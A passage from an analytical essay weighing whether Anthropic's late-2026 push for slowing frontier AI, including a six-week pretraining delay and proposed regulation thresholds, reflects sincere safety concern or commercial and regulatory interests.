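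Anthropic removed a lot from the published report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), admitted this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is similar to the race model's warning, but a company with something to hide could also use it as an excuse.

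### Who would bear the cost of new laws

Amodei has asked for laws as well as promises. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed requiring audits and giving the government power to block dangerous models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

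Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, argues that such rules let incumbents write the law and "close the club behind them", as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) paraphrases him. The thresholds exempt small companies, so the objection applies mainly to companies about to cross them. If complying cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 10% for one earning $500 million.

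Some of Amodei's other positions don't fit this reading well. A company that wanted lenient rules would probably ask Congress to overrule stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for the harm they cause. In June 2025 he opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, warning that companies might lose their incentive to be open as their models became more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

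A company can support a law and still comply with it only on paper. Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to satisfy SB 53, California's AI safety law, alongside the scaling policy it actually uses. Moderate proposals can also be an alternative to harsher ones. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence. Anthropic would do better under Amodei's plan than under that ban.

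Amodei's stated plan includes holding China back. He wants to keep export controls and prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to uphold American "monopolistic hegemony". A Chinese reader could believe he is sincere about safety and still see that the plan would keep China behind.

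### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had taken further steps without waiting for a law. The largest was to delay its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no accident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* adds that the company had moved dozens of employees to security and safety work and was moving more than 100 others.

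Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay uses up nearly half of it. But a company that works twice as fast as last year does as much in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to do in 92. Anthropic could also keep improving its existing models during the delay. Earlier in November it released Claude Fable 5.2, which took first place on an independent index of AI models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

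No rival had promised to match the delay. Freedom Bunker reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. The delay is hard for outsiders to check because they don't know when Anthropic would otherwise have started, but METR's staff inside the company may be able to find out.

Under another of its new rules, Anthropic bars a new frontier model from helping to develop later models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. So Anthropic, acting alone, accepts about a sixth to a quarter of the wait it would accept if its American rivals had to wait too. This is how a frightened company would behave, but a company that wanted a reputation for safety without slowing down much might do the same.

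Anthropic's financial interests make its safety commitments harder to judge. In September, when Amodei first called for a slowdown, the company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, takes this as a reason not to let the industry police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. The share offering on 19 November raised $81 billion, more than any before it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise may have had other causes, but investors evidently didn't think the delay would ruin the company.

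Amodei could have announced the delay before 19 November if he had wanted to use it to sell the offering. He announced it eleven days later, so it seems more likely that the company didn't want to frighten buyers or hadn't finished its plans.

Suppose an observer gives each of the four readings a 25% chance, and thinks there is a 40% chance that Anthropic would order such a delay if it was sincere, 20% if it wanted either publicity or to shape regulation, and 10% if it wanted to hold back rivals. The chance that the delay is sincere then rises to 44%, which makes sincerity the most likely reading but still less likely than the other three combined.

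January will be a better test if a rival has overtaken Anthropic by then. Anthropic would lose much more by extending the delay than it did by delaying in November, when it was ahead. If it resumes on schedule instead, METR could help by publishing whether the new model met the security and alignment goals that prompted the delay.
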